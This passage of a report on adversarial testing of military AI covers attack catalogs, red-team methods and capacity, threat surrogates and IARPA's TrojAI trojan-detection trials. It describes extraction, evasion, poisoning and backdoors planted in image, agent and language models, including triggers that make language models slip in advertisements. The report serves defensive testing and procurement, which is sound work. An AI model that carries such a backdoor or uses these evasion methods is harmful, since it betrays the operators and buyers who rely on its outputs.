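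The case studies are similarly mixed. Each is labeled "Incident" or "Exercise," and the second label includes research, according to Practical DevSecOps, a training company. In a 2020 exercise recounted by CyberDefenders, Microsoft's red team queried an internal model until it could build a working copy. The team used the copy to find inputs that the original would mishandle, then got the original to approve requests it should have refused. For the drone's testers, the case is a reason to plan extraction and evasion as one sequence, since extraction made evasion possible.

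#### NIST's taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the other catalog, published by NIST as AI 100-2. The latest edition, E2025, appeared in March 2025. It is a taxonomy that sorts and names attacks, whereas ATLAS describes an attack as a sequence of steps.

The NIST taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as the drone's vision model, from generative AI. TrustThink's *NIST AI 100-2 E2025* (2025) lists its other dimensions as the stage of the model's life cycle and the attacker's capabilities. The painted pattern is an attack on a predictive model after deployment, by someone who controls part of what the camera sees. Corrupting the images used for training is an attack at that stage by someone who controls some of the data. Prompt injection against a language model in the ground station would fall under generative AI.

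Vassilev and colleagues intend the terminology as a common language for future standards and practice guides. It follows the research literature, so an entry shows that researchers have described an attack. Unlike an ATLAS incident, an entry doesn't show that anyone has used the attack outside research.

#### Their place in defense guidance

The American test rules share the catalogs' vocabulary. Manual 5000.101 includes poisoning, evasion and extraction, and ATLAS has corresponding techniques. The Pentagon issued both that manual and its guidebook on AI-enabled systems before March 2025, so neither could have drawn on NIST's current edition. A program that wants its supplier to work from either catalog would do well to name the catalog and edition in the contract. In March 2023, MITRE's ATLAS team began working with a NATO exploratory team on threats to AI-enabled systems and on assurance,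 which means establishing that such systems can be trusted.

### Sandia's method for systems with embedded machine learning

A catalog lists possible attacks but does not explain how to investigate a particular system. Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear weapons agency, has published a method for doing so. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) adapted an existing red-team procedure to systems that contain a trained model. They examine the infrastructure around the model, the model's performance, and its resistance to adversarial attack, and they assume that a conventional cyber assessment of the whole system takes place in parallel.

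The work starts with an agreement on goals, scope and rules of engagement. In the slides *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, Smith (2023) has the people who depend on the system list their concerns and rate the consequences. The army might put "the crew misses armored vehicles" at the top. The next step is to choose the team. Smith's slides named the model's developer as a possible member, but the later paper calls for a team independent of both the developers and the mission staff, so that members don't soften their findings out of fear for their careers or working relationships.

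The team then reads the documents and, ideally, interviews the developers before touching the system. In the scanning step, it looks for places where someone could influence the model, including the data pipeline, the stored model file and the configuration settings. It also checks whether the product contains a machine-learning component. Smith and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need a sophisticated method, because replacing the model file or changing the threshold for reporting a detection could be enough. On the drone, raising that threshold would stop the vision model from reporting vehicles it had recognized, and tests using trick images would miss this weakness.

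Next, the team identifies vulnerabilities, plans how to exploit them, and carries out the attacks. Smith rates attacks on the model for ease, stealth, feasibility and effect on its output, and tells the team to document what it did not evaluate. In the impact analysis, the team meets the stakeholders again and traces each weakness from the model to the system and then to the application, to relate it to the concerns the stakeholders listed at the start. If this exposes a gap, the team can repeat any earlier step. The final report recommends remedies and should contain enough detail for others to reproduce the attacks.

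Smith and colleagues also rate how much each part of an assessment depends on each resource. "Critical" means the team can't complete that part satisfactorily without the resource.

| Resource | Infrastructure around the model | Model performance | Attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training and evaluation data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
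| Model's source code | Medium | Critical | High |
| Deployed model component | Critical | High | High |
| Operational environment | Critical | Low | Low |

These ratings are a useful guide to what a contract must secure, especially because an assessment team generally starts with only documentation, according to Smith's slides. The rating for the operational environment seems too low for attacks on the drone's model, since sunlight, distance and dust will affect whether a painted pattern fools a camera outdoors.

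Sandia's team offers the method as a starting point, without a trial comparing it with other approaches. Smith and colleagues say that the proposed defenses against adversarial attacks have had limited success, so a remedy recommended in the final report may not work. After the report, programs must verify their fixes before operational testing. For a model, that means repeating the attack, and variations of it, on the repaired version.

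### A test plan for the drone

The table below shows part of a plan the drone's testers might write from this analysis. It describes attacks only by class. A full plan would have more rows, including one for a trojan in the supplied model.

| Attacker's goal | Access | Affected component | Test venue | Measure | Decision informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model | A captured drone | Onboard computer | Laboratory | Whether testers recover a usable model, and the hours it takes | Whether to add protection against capture before the design is final |
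| Hide vehicles from the drone | Control of the vehicles' appearance, with and without a copy of the model | Vision model | Laboratory, then field | Share of vehicles missed by the model, and by model and soldier together | Whether to start production in small numbers or retrain first |
| Corrupt the next retraining | Control of some scenes the drone photographs | Training data and retrained model | Isolated copy of the training system | Share of planted images that data checks catch, and errors on withheld images | Whether to allow retraining after fielding |
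| Erase confirmed positions | The maintenance laptop | Ground station | Adversarial assessment | Time until the crew notices, and time to restore the positions | Whether to authorize the station to join military networks |
| Overload the crew | Decoys and jamming | Radio link, ground station and soldier | Field exercise | Minutes from detection to a confirmed position | Full-rate production, crew size and training |

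Testers choose each venue according to what they need to control. In a laboratory, they can change one feature of a pattern at a time and try thousands of images cheaply. A field test of the same attack shows whether the pattern still works on a muddy truck while a soldier is checking the picture. If the results differ, comparing them helps testers find out why.

The measures in a test plan need to be chosen as carefully as the attacks. The Department of War wants developmental tests to show whether a system can prevent mission failures, detect anomalies, determine their cause, report them, support a remedy and recover. In the laptop row, recording only whether the intruder deleted positions would leave most of these abilities unmeasured. Each measure also needs a threshold, and for the evasion row the plan must set the attack's strength in advance.

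Writing down the decision beside each attack helps the team check the schedule. If the first chance to try extraction comes after the army has frozen the drone's design, the result will come too late to change the onboard computer cheaply. The team could then run the test earlier or replace it with one that can still influence a decision.

### What a catalog can miss

A plan that follows a catalog is easy to inspect. A reviewer can see that it includes four kinds of evasion and no poisoning, and can compare it with another program's plan because both use the same names for attacks. But catalog coverage, like compliance with the manual's list of attacks, is weak evidence of how hard the testers tried.

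Catalogs also lag attackers. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) described how unknown attackers exploited a weakness in Ray, a tool for running AI workloads, for seven months. Security scans had omitted the weakness because of a dispute over whether it was a fault or a feature. The center added techniques to the ATLAS catalog after studying this and other cases. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 101 the following May, so a plan based on the earlier release could have substantial gaps.

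For a military buyer, what is being added matters as much as how quickly. The techniques added in September 2025 dealt mostly with AI agents and language models, and the organizations that Cunningham and Dotter thank for contributing are largely banks, technology companies and other businesses. Their experience would help testers examine a language model in the drone's ground station, which Manual 5000.101 doesn't cover. They are less likely to have faced an armored unit that mixes decoys with real vehicles and times its jamming to overload a tired crew. Armies that have seen such tactics may also keep them secret.

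A maturity level also doesn't indicate how likely an attack is. One ATLAS case involves losses of more than $77 million after an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. It shows that criminals will attack AI for money, but not how likely a particular army is to attack a particular drone. ATT&CK is more useful for attribution. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that ATT&CK's October release includes 182 groups and 61 campaigns, which a tester can compare with the expected enemy. The September 2025 inventory of ATLAS had 33 case studies but no category for groups.

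One reply to these objections is to update the plan as intelligence comes in. MITRE has shortened its own cycle with monthly releases and rapid-response reports, and in February 2026 it published a quick analysis that matched the risks of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to ATLAS (MITRE, 2026). A military program can add classified threat assessments with help from the organizations that supply intelligence to its test teams. But updates can't reveal an attack that no one has observed, and they are of little use if the program's approved plan sets aside no time or money for new tests.

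Free-play testing deals with part of that problem. The red team or opposing force is assigned a mission to disrupt and chooses its own methods. It might discover that parking trucks beside a row of wrecks confuses both the model and the soldier, an attack that no one had listed. Results are harder to compare, however, because they depend on the team's skill and luck, and another team might find nothing. Programs can make them more comparable by scripting the first part of an event, leaving the rest open, and afterwards labeling each free-play action with the closest ATLAS technique. Any action without a match can be considered for the next plan, and for the public catalog if security rules allow the team to report it.

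## Who plays the adversary

The value of a free-play test depends on who attacks the system. Even a scripted test needs people with permission to attack, access to the system, and equipment that behaves like the enemy's. The US military divides this work among several organizations. For the reconnaissance drone, an operational test agency would plan the event, a cyber red team would attack the ground station, another organization would bring decoys and jammers, and laboratory specialists might attack the vision model. The main American organizations compare as follows.

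| Performer | Authority to test | Independence | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test agency | Statute and department manuals | Separate from the program office and supplier | The complete system, plus the model and data that the program manager must provide | Too few people with AI and cyber skills |
| Certified cyber red team | A department instruction and the network owner's approval | Outside the program it attacks | The starting position in the test plan | Shortage of skilled operators and advanced tools |
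| Super Intelligence Office, formerly the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | A role in AI assurance policy | Also helps forces adopt AI | Models under development | Does not run operational tests |
| National laboratory or federally funded research center | A government sponsor's request | No product to sell, but dependent on sponsors | Whatever the sponsor and supplier agree to share | A small pool of experts in high demand |
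| Contractor's own team | Its contract | Works for the seller | Usually the fullest | Needs an outside check |

### Test agencies and certified red teams

Operational test agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, plan and judge adversarial assessments but don't have to supply the attackers. Their separation from the program office protects them when the results are bad.

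Testers are constrained mainly by a lack of skills. In *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, Bertuca (2025) summarized the operational test office's fiscal 2024 annual report and reported that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI and cyber warfare.

DoD Cyber Red Teams play the attackers in an adversarial assessment. According to ExecutiveGov, a DoD instruction defines these teams' scope and authority, assigns the processes for validating their qualifications and skills, and specifies who must evaluate the risks of an assessment. These controls are prudent because a careless intrusion on a live network could interrupt a real mission.

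A certified team also needs permission to operate on the particular network it will test. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the operational test office's work with mission owners to get red teams timely approval, especially on sensitive networks. A program that books a team without arranging this approval could run out of test time while the team waits.

Certification for cyber work is weaker evidence that a team can attack a trained model, because that takes knowledge of machine learning. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E was still holding working groups on the methods and tools that "counter-AI/ML Red Teams" would need. The drone's program manager should therefore ask which models a team has attacked before and what access it had to them.

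Some red teams, called close access teams, enter buildings to test physical security and see whether an intruder can reach the networks. DOT&E reported that these teams carried out nine missions in fiscal 2025 and found weaknesses at several facilities that would have allowed a later cyber attack. For the drone, such a team could test how hard it is to reach the maintenance laptop, which the other testers might receive at the start.

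The Army funds work on cyber weaknesses in its weapons through a separate budget line, the Cyberspace Operational-Resilience Assessment - Platform. HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities* lists a $10.1 million request for fiscal 2025 and cites section 1647 of the fiscal 2016 defense authorization act as part of the program's mandate. The request doesn't show how many weapons a team attacked or how hard.

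The Army's testers are also a target. In fiscal 2025, the Army's test command and the operational test office began assessing the Army's own test organizations. The assessment covers buildings, networks, staff and operational security, and includes a phishing exercise. The Army will be the first service to do this, according to DOT&E. For an AI program, the test images withheld from the supplier would be among the most important data to protect.

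### Specialists, laboratories and suppliers

The former Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has helped prepare attacks on AI but has not been the main attacker. It recommended the technology for a first round of tabletop exercises in fiscal 2023, according to that year's edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*. DOT&E was also arranging to get models under development from the office for pilot assessments and red-team training. Early access lets a red team practice on a model while its developers still have time to change it.

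But the same office has helped bring AI into the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. It therefore has an interest in the technology's success. A buyer could use the office's models and advice but leave the judgment to an operational test agency.

National laboratories and federally funded research centers supply expertise that uniformed teams often lack. The research centers are privately run but work mainly for the government. Both take part in the Advanced Cyber Operations team of the operational test office (DOT&E), a pool of master-level operators that also draws on certified red teams, universities and industry. According to the fiscal 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, the team supported cyber tests of the F-35 and F-22 aircraft and of a new nuclear missile that year. In fiscal 2023 it examined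 military data stores, aircraft transponders and industrial control systems, and prepared to assess AI.

A shared pool lets a program borrow an expert it couldn't justify employing full time, but programs must compete for the same people. DOT&E expected demand for the pool to keep growing and reported that red-team pay had not kept pace with private-sector salaries.

Suppliers know their products best and can test them earliest. A contractor's team can inspect a drone's source code and repeat an attack after every change to the model. But the team works for a company that wants the sale, and it may learn of a fault months before the buyer does. Government staff must observe a contractor's cyber tests, which gives the buyer some protection.

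Commercial cloud services show how a supplier can limit outside testing. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E reported that existing contracts did not let the department independently assess the security of vendor-owned infrastructure, even as critical missions and classified data moved onto it. A year later, the department's joint cloud contracts and recent legislation both required realistic assessments, but DOT&E reported that limited access still prevented them. A drone program whose supplier trains or hosts its model on a commercial cloud could face the same obstacle, even if its contract includes a right to test.

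Volunteers recruited through bug bounties are another source of attackers, though they usually work with narrower access and for a shorter time.

### Making the enemy realistic

A skilled team can still imitate the wrong enemy. In field exercises, an opposing force supplies human opponents who adapt. Aggressor units, such as the Space Force's Range and Aggressor Squadron, play the enemy in training. To test the drone, an opposing force would need troops who know how the expected enemy hides its vehicles and when it uses jammers.

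Cyber attackers can also join the opposing force. In fiscal 2023, the operational test office (DOT&E) combined intelligence specialists, red teams that entered networks before an exercise and red teams that attacked during it into one cyber opposing force. The force's leaders explained to the exercise controllers how an intrusion would affect the mission, and the controllers added those effects to the scenario. DOT&E considered this useful training for command staff. It is weaker evidence about a particular system than a real interruption, because the controllers partly estimate the harm.

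#### The Center for Countermeasures

Testers simulate much of the enemy with equipment. The Center for Countermeasures, a joint-service activity within the operational test office, specializes in testing defenses for aircraft and vehicles. It supported more than 25 such tests in fiscal 2025 with missile simulators, radio-frequency emitters and lasers, according to DOT&E.

Most of that work concerned missile warning and similar defenses, but some of it applies directly to machine vision. At the T-REX 25-2 experiment, the center provided inflatable decoys for a contest in which drone teams had to identify targets. The drone's testers could use similar decoys to try to overload its crew.

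The center has also identified a way to simulate an enemy laser attack on lidar, the sensor that measures distance with pulses of light. The Army would use this method in forthcoming tests of an autonomous transport vehicle, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*. The attack is a form of evasion through the sensor and requires no knowledge of the model. Because that account describes only future tests, it offers no evidence yet of how the attack affects the vehicle.

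#### How a surrogate earns trust

The Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA) connects testers with the intelligence agencies. The operational test office and the Defense Intelligence Agency established it jointly in 2000. Analysts first study the enemy's equipment, using an actual example if the government can obtain one. Developers then build a physical device or digital model as a surrogate. TETRA leads the verification, validation and certification of the surrogate, which includes assessing the uncertainty about how closely it resembles the real system.

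That last step affects how far a result applies beyond the test. If the drone works well against a jammer weaker than the enemy's, the result is little evidence of how it will perform in combat. If the surrogate is stronger than the real jammer, the army may spend money on protection it doesn't need. TETRA also maintains a database covering over 2,000 surrogates, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment, and about 3,380 threats, which test agencies can consult when planning.

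Testers still lack many of the surrogates they want. DOT&E, the operational test office, warned in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that potential enemies were developing weapons faster than the Defense Department could produce validated, high-fidelity models of them. Recent Navy electronic warfare programs had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community for operational tests. The Army no longer had its own fighter aircraft to use as targets for air defense sensors and had to seek them from other services.

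The office's advice for air defense ranges also suits tests of the drone. The office recommends enough movable surrogates to represent each type of enemy vehicle, with accurate reflective properties and coatings, and with the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use. A vision model may respond to a coating or a fold of netting that a soldier would ignore, so testing the drone against bare hulks or friendly trucks would give an unreliable estimate of how often it misses real enemy vehicles.

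Intelligence support is less established for attacks on AI than for missiles. TETRA has boards of intelligence staff, testers, companies and academics that review radio-frequency and infrared threats, but in fiscal 2025 it was still developing a first version of a board for AI. Its most substantial AI effort that year covered 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare and produced 19 reports. This work would help someone testing against a jammer that learns, but it does not settle who would certify that a painted pattern or a set of poisoned images resembles what an enemy would use.

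### How many attackers the department has

The best public evidence on red-team capacity comes from the Cyber Assessment Program, which Congress established in fiscal 2003. Through it, the operational test office pays for red teams to imitate advanced enemies during major exercises and for analysts from test agencies and research centers to assess the results. The program examines whether combatant commands and services can continue their missions under cyber attack, and it was not set up to test individual purchases.

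The evidence still bears on acquisition because both kinds of work rely on the same community of red teams. DOT&E warned in fiscal 2023 that red-team shortfalls would make both acquisition activities and preparation for war inadequate. Some assessments also concern particular systems. In fiscal 2025 the program produced six reports on the Joint Fires Network, identifying weaknesses early enough for developers to start fixing them. Another assessment informed a commander's decision to extend an information technology service from its first bases to the whole Department of the Air Force.

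Complaints about the shortage go back years. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* described a "widening gap" between the department's red teams and the capabilities of hostile states. A later report from the office, quoted by Breaking Defense (2022), described the teams as "stretched thin by high demand" and without the resources to imitate sophisticated enemies routinely. The chapters for fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2025 allow a closer comparison. The totals for fiscal 2023 and 2025 are sums of the events listed.

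| Fiscal year | Events | Red-team staff | Tools | Preparation for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 49 | Few master-level operators; experienced people leaving for industry | Limited toolsets, and limited money to add to them | Working group formed to identify methods, measures and tools |
| 2023 | 50 | Many experienced operators lost over several years | No development pipeline for advanced tools; automation project begun | First tabletop exercises; a persistent test range for AI |
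| 2025 | 72 | More trained teams needed | Work on cloud-based and AI-enhanced tools | Three working-group meetings; one event labeled AI and machine learning |

According to Bertuca, testers still lacked expertise in AI and cyber warfare in fiscal 2024. The program continued that year, and DOT&E lists a cyber assessment of US European Command among its reports.

The number of events rose by nearly half between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, which is compatible with the reports of a shortage. An event can be anything from a tabletop discussion to a campaign lasting months, and the categories changed over the period. In 2025, twelve events concerned "non-kinetic effects" such as jamming and offensive cyber operations, a broader category than the program had used in 2022. The totals don't measure whether each red team had the time and skill to imitate an advanced enemy.

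None of these chapters gives the number of operators, vacancies, or requests the teams turned down. The office also funds red teams and regularly argues for more money for them, so it is not a neutral source. Its account is still credible because its complaint is consistent and it names specific causes, such as private-sector pay. But the chapters don't give enough information to calculate how many more drone programs the teams could serve if Congress doubled their budget.

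#### Why more staff would not be enough

In fiscal 2022 the office listed the reasons its red teams fell short of advanced enemies. The teams had too little time on the networks, limited tools and deficient tactics. Exercises imposed unrealistic rules, and nobody planned a coherent campaign from beginning to end. New recruits would help with only some of these problems.

Limited time was perhaps the easiest problem to address. An ordinary exercise or test gives a red team one or two weeks, while a hostile state can wait inside a network for months. The office therefore expanded what it first called persistent cyber operations, in which a red team explores a network over a long period and hands its access to another team when the exercise starts. One such operation in fiscal 2023 lasted about six months and involved three red teams. The office listed six of these campaigns in fiscal 2025.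 It believes they also make better use of scarce red teams, because one intrusion can serve several commands' exercises.

The rules of exercises have proved harder to change. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E reported that commands seldom permitted realistic effects and gave training objectives priority. Some commands accepted more realism the following year. In fiscal 2025, commands were still cautious about attacks that might jeopardize training objectives, although they allowed controlled, low-impact effects. This caution is understandable when thousands of troops have assembled to practice something else. A test of the drone could allow bolder attacks, because its purpose would be to learn how the system fails.

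Secrecy also limits red teams. Intelligence on the most advanced enemies is often classified so highly that assessment teams can't use all of it, a problem the office reported in both 2022 and 2023. A red team may therefore have the skill to carry out an attack but not know that the enemy favors it.

#### When a red team fails to get in

In at least two commands in fiscal 2022, red teams could not penetrate the headquarters network or move around it, even after the controllers had given them access. In fiscal 2025, the office again observed that teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access, and argued that the teams needed more resources. Both observations could mean that defenses had improved, that red teams had fallen behind, or both. In 2022 the office credited the commands with hardening their networks, but outsiders cannot check that without an independent measure of the red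 teams' skill, which they don't have.

In Navy exercises in fiscal 2025, crews reported more cyber incidents to their superiors when red teams attacked their ships. DOT&E attributed the improvement to an embedded defense team and to planned responses that the defenders circulated before each assessment. Those preparations may be good practice at any time, but a crew that receives them just before an assessment may also guess that an attack is coming.

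#### The section 1507 duty

Congress has asked for closer attention to the red teams, and DOT&E cites section 1507 of the fiscal 2024 defense authorization act as its basis for monitoring and reporting on their capabilities. In fiscal 2025 it did this partly through a working group with the red-team community. It aimed to improve the teams' tools, let them share findings across the services, automate data collection, and widen the range of attacks that commands approve.

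These are sensible measures, and the chapter describes them as work in progress. It does not rate individual teams or specify an adequate staffing level. Congress or a program manager would need such figures to tell whether the shortage was easing. The office also planned to study the effects of recent cuts to the wider test workforce.

#### Attackers who can attack AI

The program has prepared for AI more slowly than the technology has advanced. It formed its working group in fiscal 2022, and in fiscal 2023 reported developing new attacks on AI and machine learning. In October 2024 it took part in an event at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana, that paired attacking and defending AI systems to help the department learn how to evaluate their cybersecurity. DOT&E published no success rates from the event. Several organizations, including US Indo-Pacific Command and DARPA, wanted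 assessments of AI-enabled capabilities in fiscal 2026. DARPA also has its own project to build an AI red team.

Only one of the 72 events listed for fiscal 2025 carries the AI and machine learning label. Others may have included AI without the label, since commands already use it in some of their systems. Even so, the count suggests that a program office looking to borrow an experienced AI red team in 2025 would have found few people who had red-teamed AI in a real military system. DOT&E also called for cyber test teams to gain more expertise in using AI for attack and defense.

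### Working with allies

Allies share some of these attackers and threat simulators. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, administers the International Test and Evaluation Program and reported that it had 34 agreements in effect during fiscal 2025. An agreement may do no more than let countries exchange equipment or use each other's ranges, so a completed trial is better evidence that the arrangement works.

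Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States test airborne electronic warfare together, with support from TETRA and the Center for Countermeasures. A trial in Australia evaluated radar jamming techniques and chaff, the reflective material that aircraft release to confuse radar. A trial in the United States simulated friendly aircraft and their countermeasures against a sophisticated enemy air defense system, and one in Canada tested a modeling tool for electro-optical and infrared sensors. The four countries therefore have practical experience of building a shared adversary for tests, which should make their results easier to compare.

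Canada has also had the United States play the adversary. Under a separate agreement that ran until March 2026, the US Naval Research Laboratory provided technical staff and a Learjet carrying anti-ship missile simulators for tests of a Canadian ship defense system at sea. This let Canada test against a realistic threat without building its own simulators.

Germany's cooperation is closer to AI, but it concerns measurement. One agreement, due to run until October 2026, let the US Army's test command transfer recording instruments and software to the German armed forces' robotics researchers so the two countries could standardize tests of autonomous vehicles. A joint working group on instruments for such tests has a mandate until 2028. Good recordings would help testers work out why an autonomous vehicle failed under attack, but testers would still need someone else to carry out the attack.

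NATO's exploratory work with MITRE's ATLAS team is research, not a standing team that attacks systems before a member buys them. Exercises bring in more countries. The Cyber Assessment Program extended its exercise assessments to allies and partners in fiscal 2023, and in 2025 the Center for Countermeasures supplied simulated missile threats to exercises in Thailand and Indonesia. A British or Australian program buying the drone could draw on the four-nation work for realistic jamming. To attack the vision model, it would need a separate arrangement with people who have different skills.

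## Laboratory trials of detectors for hidden backdoors

Accuracy tests tend to miss trojans, so a buyer might also scan the delivered model for them and reject it if the scan flags it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, tested this idea in its TrojAI program, which began in 2020. In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) assume that an outside company has built a model and that procurement staff must check it on delivery. The staff have the model but may know little about how the supplier trained it.

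An IARPA fact sheet (2024) describes trojan triggers that exist naturally in the world but are present only when the attacker wants them. Its example is a model that classifies people as possible soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues.

### Building models with known trojans

Experimenters can score a detector only if they know which models contain trojans, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built 19,264 models and planted trojans in about half of them.

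The early image rounds used pictures of street scenes with a traffic sign pasted on. Some of the pictures also had a colored polygon, which served as the trigger, and a changed label. A model trained on the mixture classified signs correctly unless the polygon was present. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one color. Others tinted the whole picture like a photo filter, so detectors that looked for a small patch had trouble finding them.

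Later rounds used object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. One trigger made the detector miss a zebra with a patch on it but still find the other zebras nearby.

To plant backdoors in reinforcement learning agents, the experimenters changed the reward during training. One agent that had learned to cross a grid safely would walk into lava when it saw a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares. In a more physically realistic simulation, a wheeled vehicle headed for its goal until other moving objects flanked or tailed it, then pursued an obstacle it should have avoided. An enemy could produce this kind of trigger without touching the vehicle's software or sensors.

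The triggers were words and phrases in the text rounds and altered features of files or network traffic in the cybersecurity rounds. For large language models, the team began with fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. It later trained models to answer a question correctly and then move into an advertisement, worded differently each time.

#### The sealed rounds

Research teams received a set of training models to develop their detectors on. They then submitted each detector as a self-contained software package, and NIST ran it in a virtual machine with no network connection, on models the team had never seen. The detector had to return a probability that each model contained a trojan. This arrangement stopped researchers from examining the test models by hand, which would be impractical for a buyer with many deliveries.

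Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they might have tuned a detector to the test set by trial and error. NIST held back another set of models to check for this. It also released fewer training models in later rounds, in some cases only one clean model and one with a trojan.

The main measure became the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

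The test models may have been better made than a supplier's. NIST tried to make them accurate and resistant to ordinary adversarial images, because detectors kept mistaking poor training for sabotage. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* collection holds models left out of the published rounds, some because they were spares and others because they weren't accurate enough or their trojans didn't work reliably enough. A scanner in an acquisition program would have to handle any model a supplier delivered.

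### Weight analysis

Planting a trojan changes some of a model's parameters, or weights. Weight analysis looks for traces of this change without running the model.

1. The tester gathers reference models of a similar design, some clean and some with trojans.
2. Software reduces each model's weights to a set of measurements, such as averages, extreme values and properties of the matrices in each layer.
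3. A classifier learns which measurements distinguish the two groups.
4. The tester takes the same measurements from the delivered model, and the classifier gives it a score.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego found one such trace in models whose trigger makes them give the same answer to every input. Because such a model has to give that answer for a very wide range of inputs, large positive weights tend to accumulate in the part of the final layer that produces it. A standard statistical test for outliers can then identify the suspicious answer.

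*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simpler approach that uses the weights themselves as the measurements and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It works best when the tester can subtract the weights of a known starting model, leaving only what the supplier changed. Without a common starting point, similar models can store the same skill in different places, because the order of units inside a network is arbitrary. Sorting the weights by size helps with this, and in one set of small digit-reading models trained from scratch, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards information about position, and for one family of TrojAI models that shared a pretrained starting point, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

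### Trigger inversion

In trigger inversion, the tester tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image model, the tester starts with clean pictures of one class, such as trucks, and chooses a wrong answer, such as "car." Software repeatedly calculates and makes small changes to the pictures that push the model towards that answer, producing a candidate patch. If a small patch changes the answer on many different pictures, the model may have a trojan. The tester repeats the search for other pairs of classes and compares the results, because a planted trigger is usually smaller and easier to find than an accidental one.

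In one object-detection round, detectors had 10 minutes per model, but some existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours. A team led by Purdue University wrote a scanner, ODSCAN, that narrowed its search to the most promising classes and parts of the image and finished in a few hundred seconds.

Text needs a different technique because software can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness. One solution represents each unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, adjusts those probabilities, and tests the most likely words. For large language models, the Purdue-led team's BAIT scanner looked for the attacker's intended output rather than the trigger. It tried possible first words and checked whether the model continued with an unusually predictable sequence. On 125 language models, BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the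 older methods.

Weight analysis gives a buyer a score that may be hard to explain to a supplier, while trigger inversion can produce a patch or phrase that both buyer and supplier can test.

### Results by domain

The table shows the range, across rounds, of the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report in their chapters on the two methods. Not every method has a score for every round.

| Domain | Models built | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
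|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6,790 | 0.99 (one round) | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detection | 918 | 0.75–0.96 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6,882 | 0.77–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | 194 | None given | 1.00 (one round) |

These scores are good for a problem that had received little research by 2019. They don't show that one method is better than another, because many come from different rounds. The reinforcement-learning scores listed under trigger inversion also appear to come from a related technique, which measures how strongly each observation affects the agent's choices and doesn't reconstruct a trigger.

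The perfect score for language models deserves the most caution. The sealed test had only 12 models, and their trojans were unusually easy to expose. Each trigger phrase had appeared so often in training that a model would complete it from the first word. Given "mercury," a model trained on "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words. The later trojans, which produced newly worded advertisements, should be harder to detect with a scanner that looks for a fixed sequence. Reese and colleagues themselves describe large language models as an unsolved security problem and say that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection infeasible.

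### What makes a detector fail

Model size is one factor in how hard a trojan is to detect. When a large model performs a simple task, many of its weights contribute little to the output, so a trojan can spread across them and leave only faint traces. Researchers at the International Computer Science Institute held the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. They cautioned that larger models also yield more measurements, so the analysis needs more reference models to avoid misleading patterns.

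A detector's accuracy also depends on how the attacker plants the trojan. NIST studied 14 of the better detectors from an image round of February 2021 and found that changing the fraction of training images that contained the trigger shifted their accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average. The final report contradicts itself on the direction of this effect. In the analysis, trojans were harder to detect when more images contained the trigger, but the conclusion lists lower fractions as the difficult case. A buyer therefore can't use this result to decide which attacks a detector is likely to miss. The team could also test only about 300 of the roughly 900 million combinations that the round's settings allowed.

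#### Unfamiliar models

A delivered model will differ from the ones that a detector's developers used. To see how much this matters, NIST ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Detectors from an SRI International team did well on the third round but did not do well on the first two. Some detectors from a Purdue and Rutgers team did well on the first and third rounds and reasonably well on the second. All three rounds involved the same kind of task, so this was only a mild test of how well detectors work on unfamiliar models.

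Some detectors transferred to new settings. SRI's detector for reinforcement learning scored 0.99 in one grid world and 0.98 in another without adjustment, though both worlds involved avoiding lava. Moving a detector between fields, such as from images to text, took the teams considerable work. An army with a detector that worked on road signs would need to test it on aerial pictures of vehicles before relying on it for a reconnaissance drone.

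#### Attackers who know the detector

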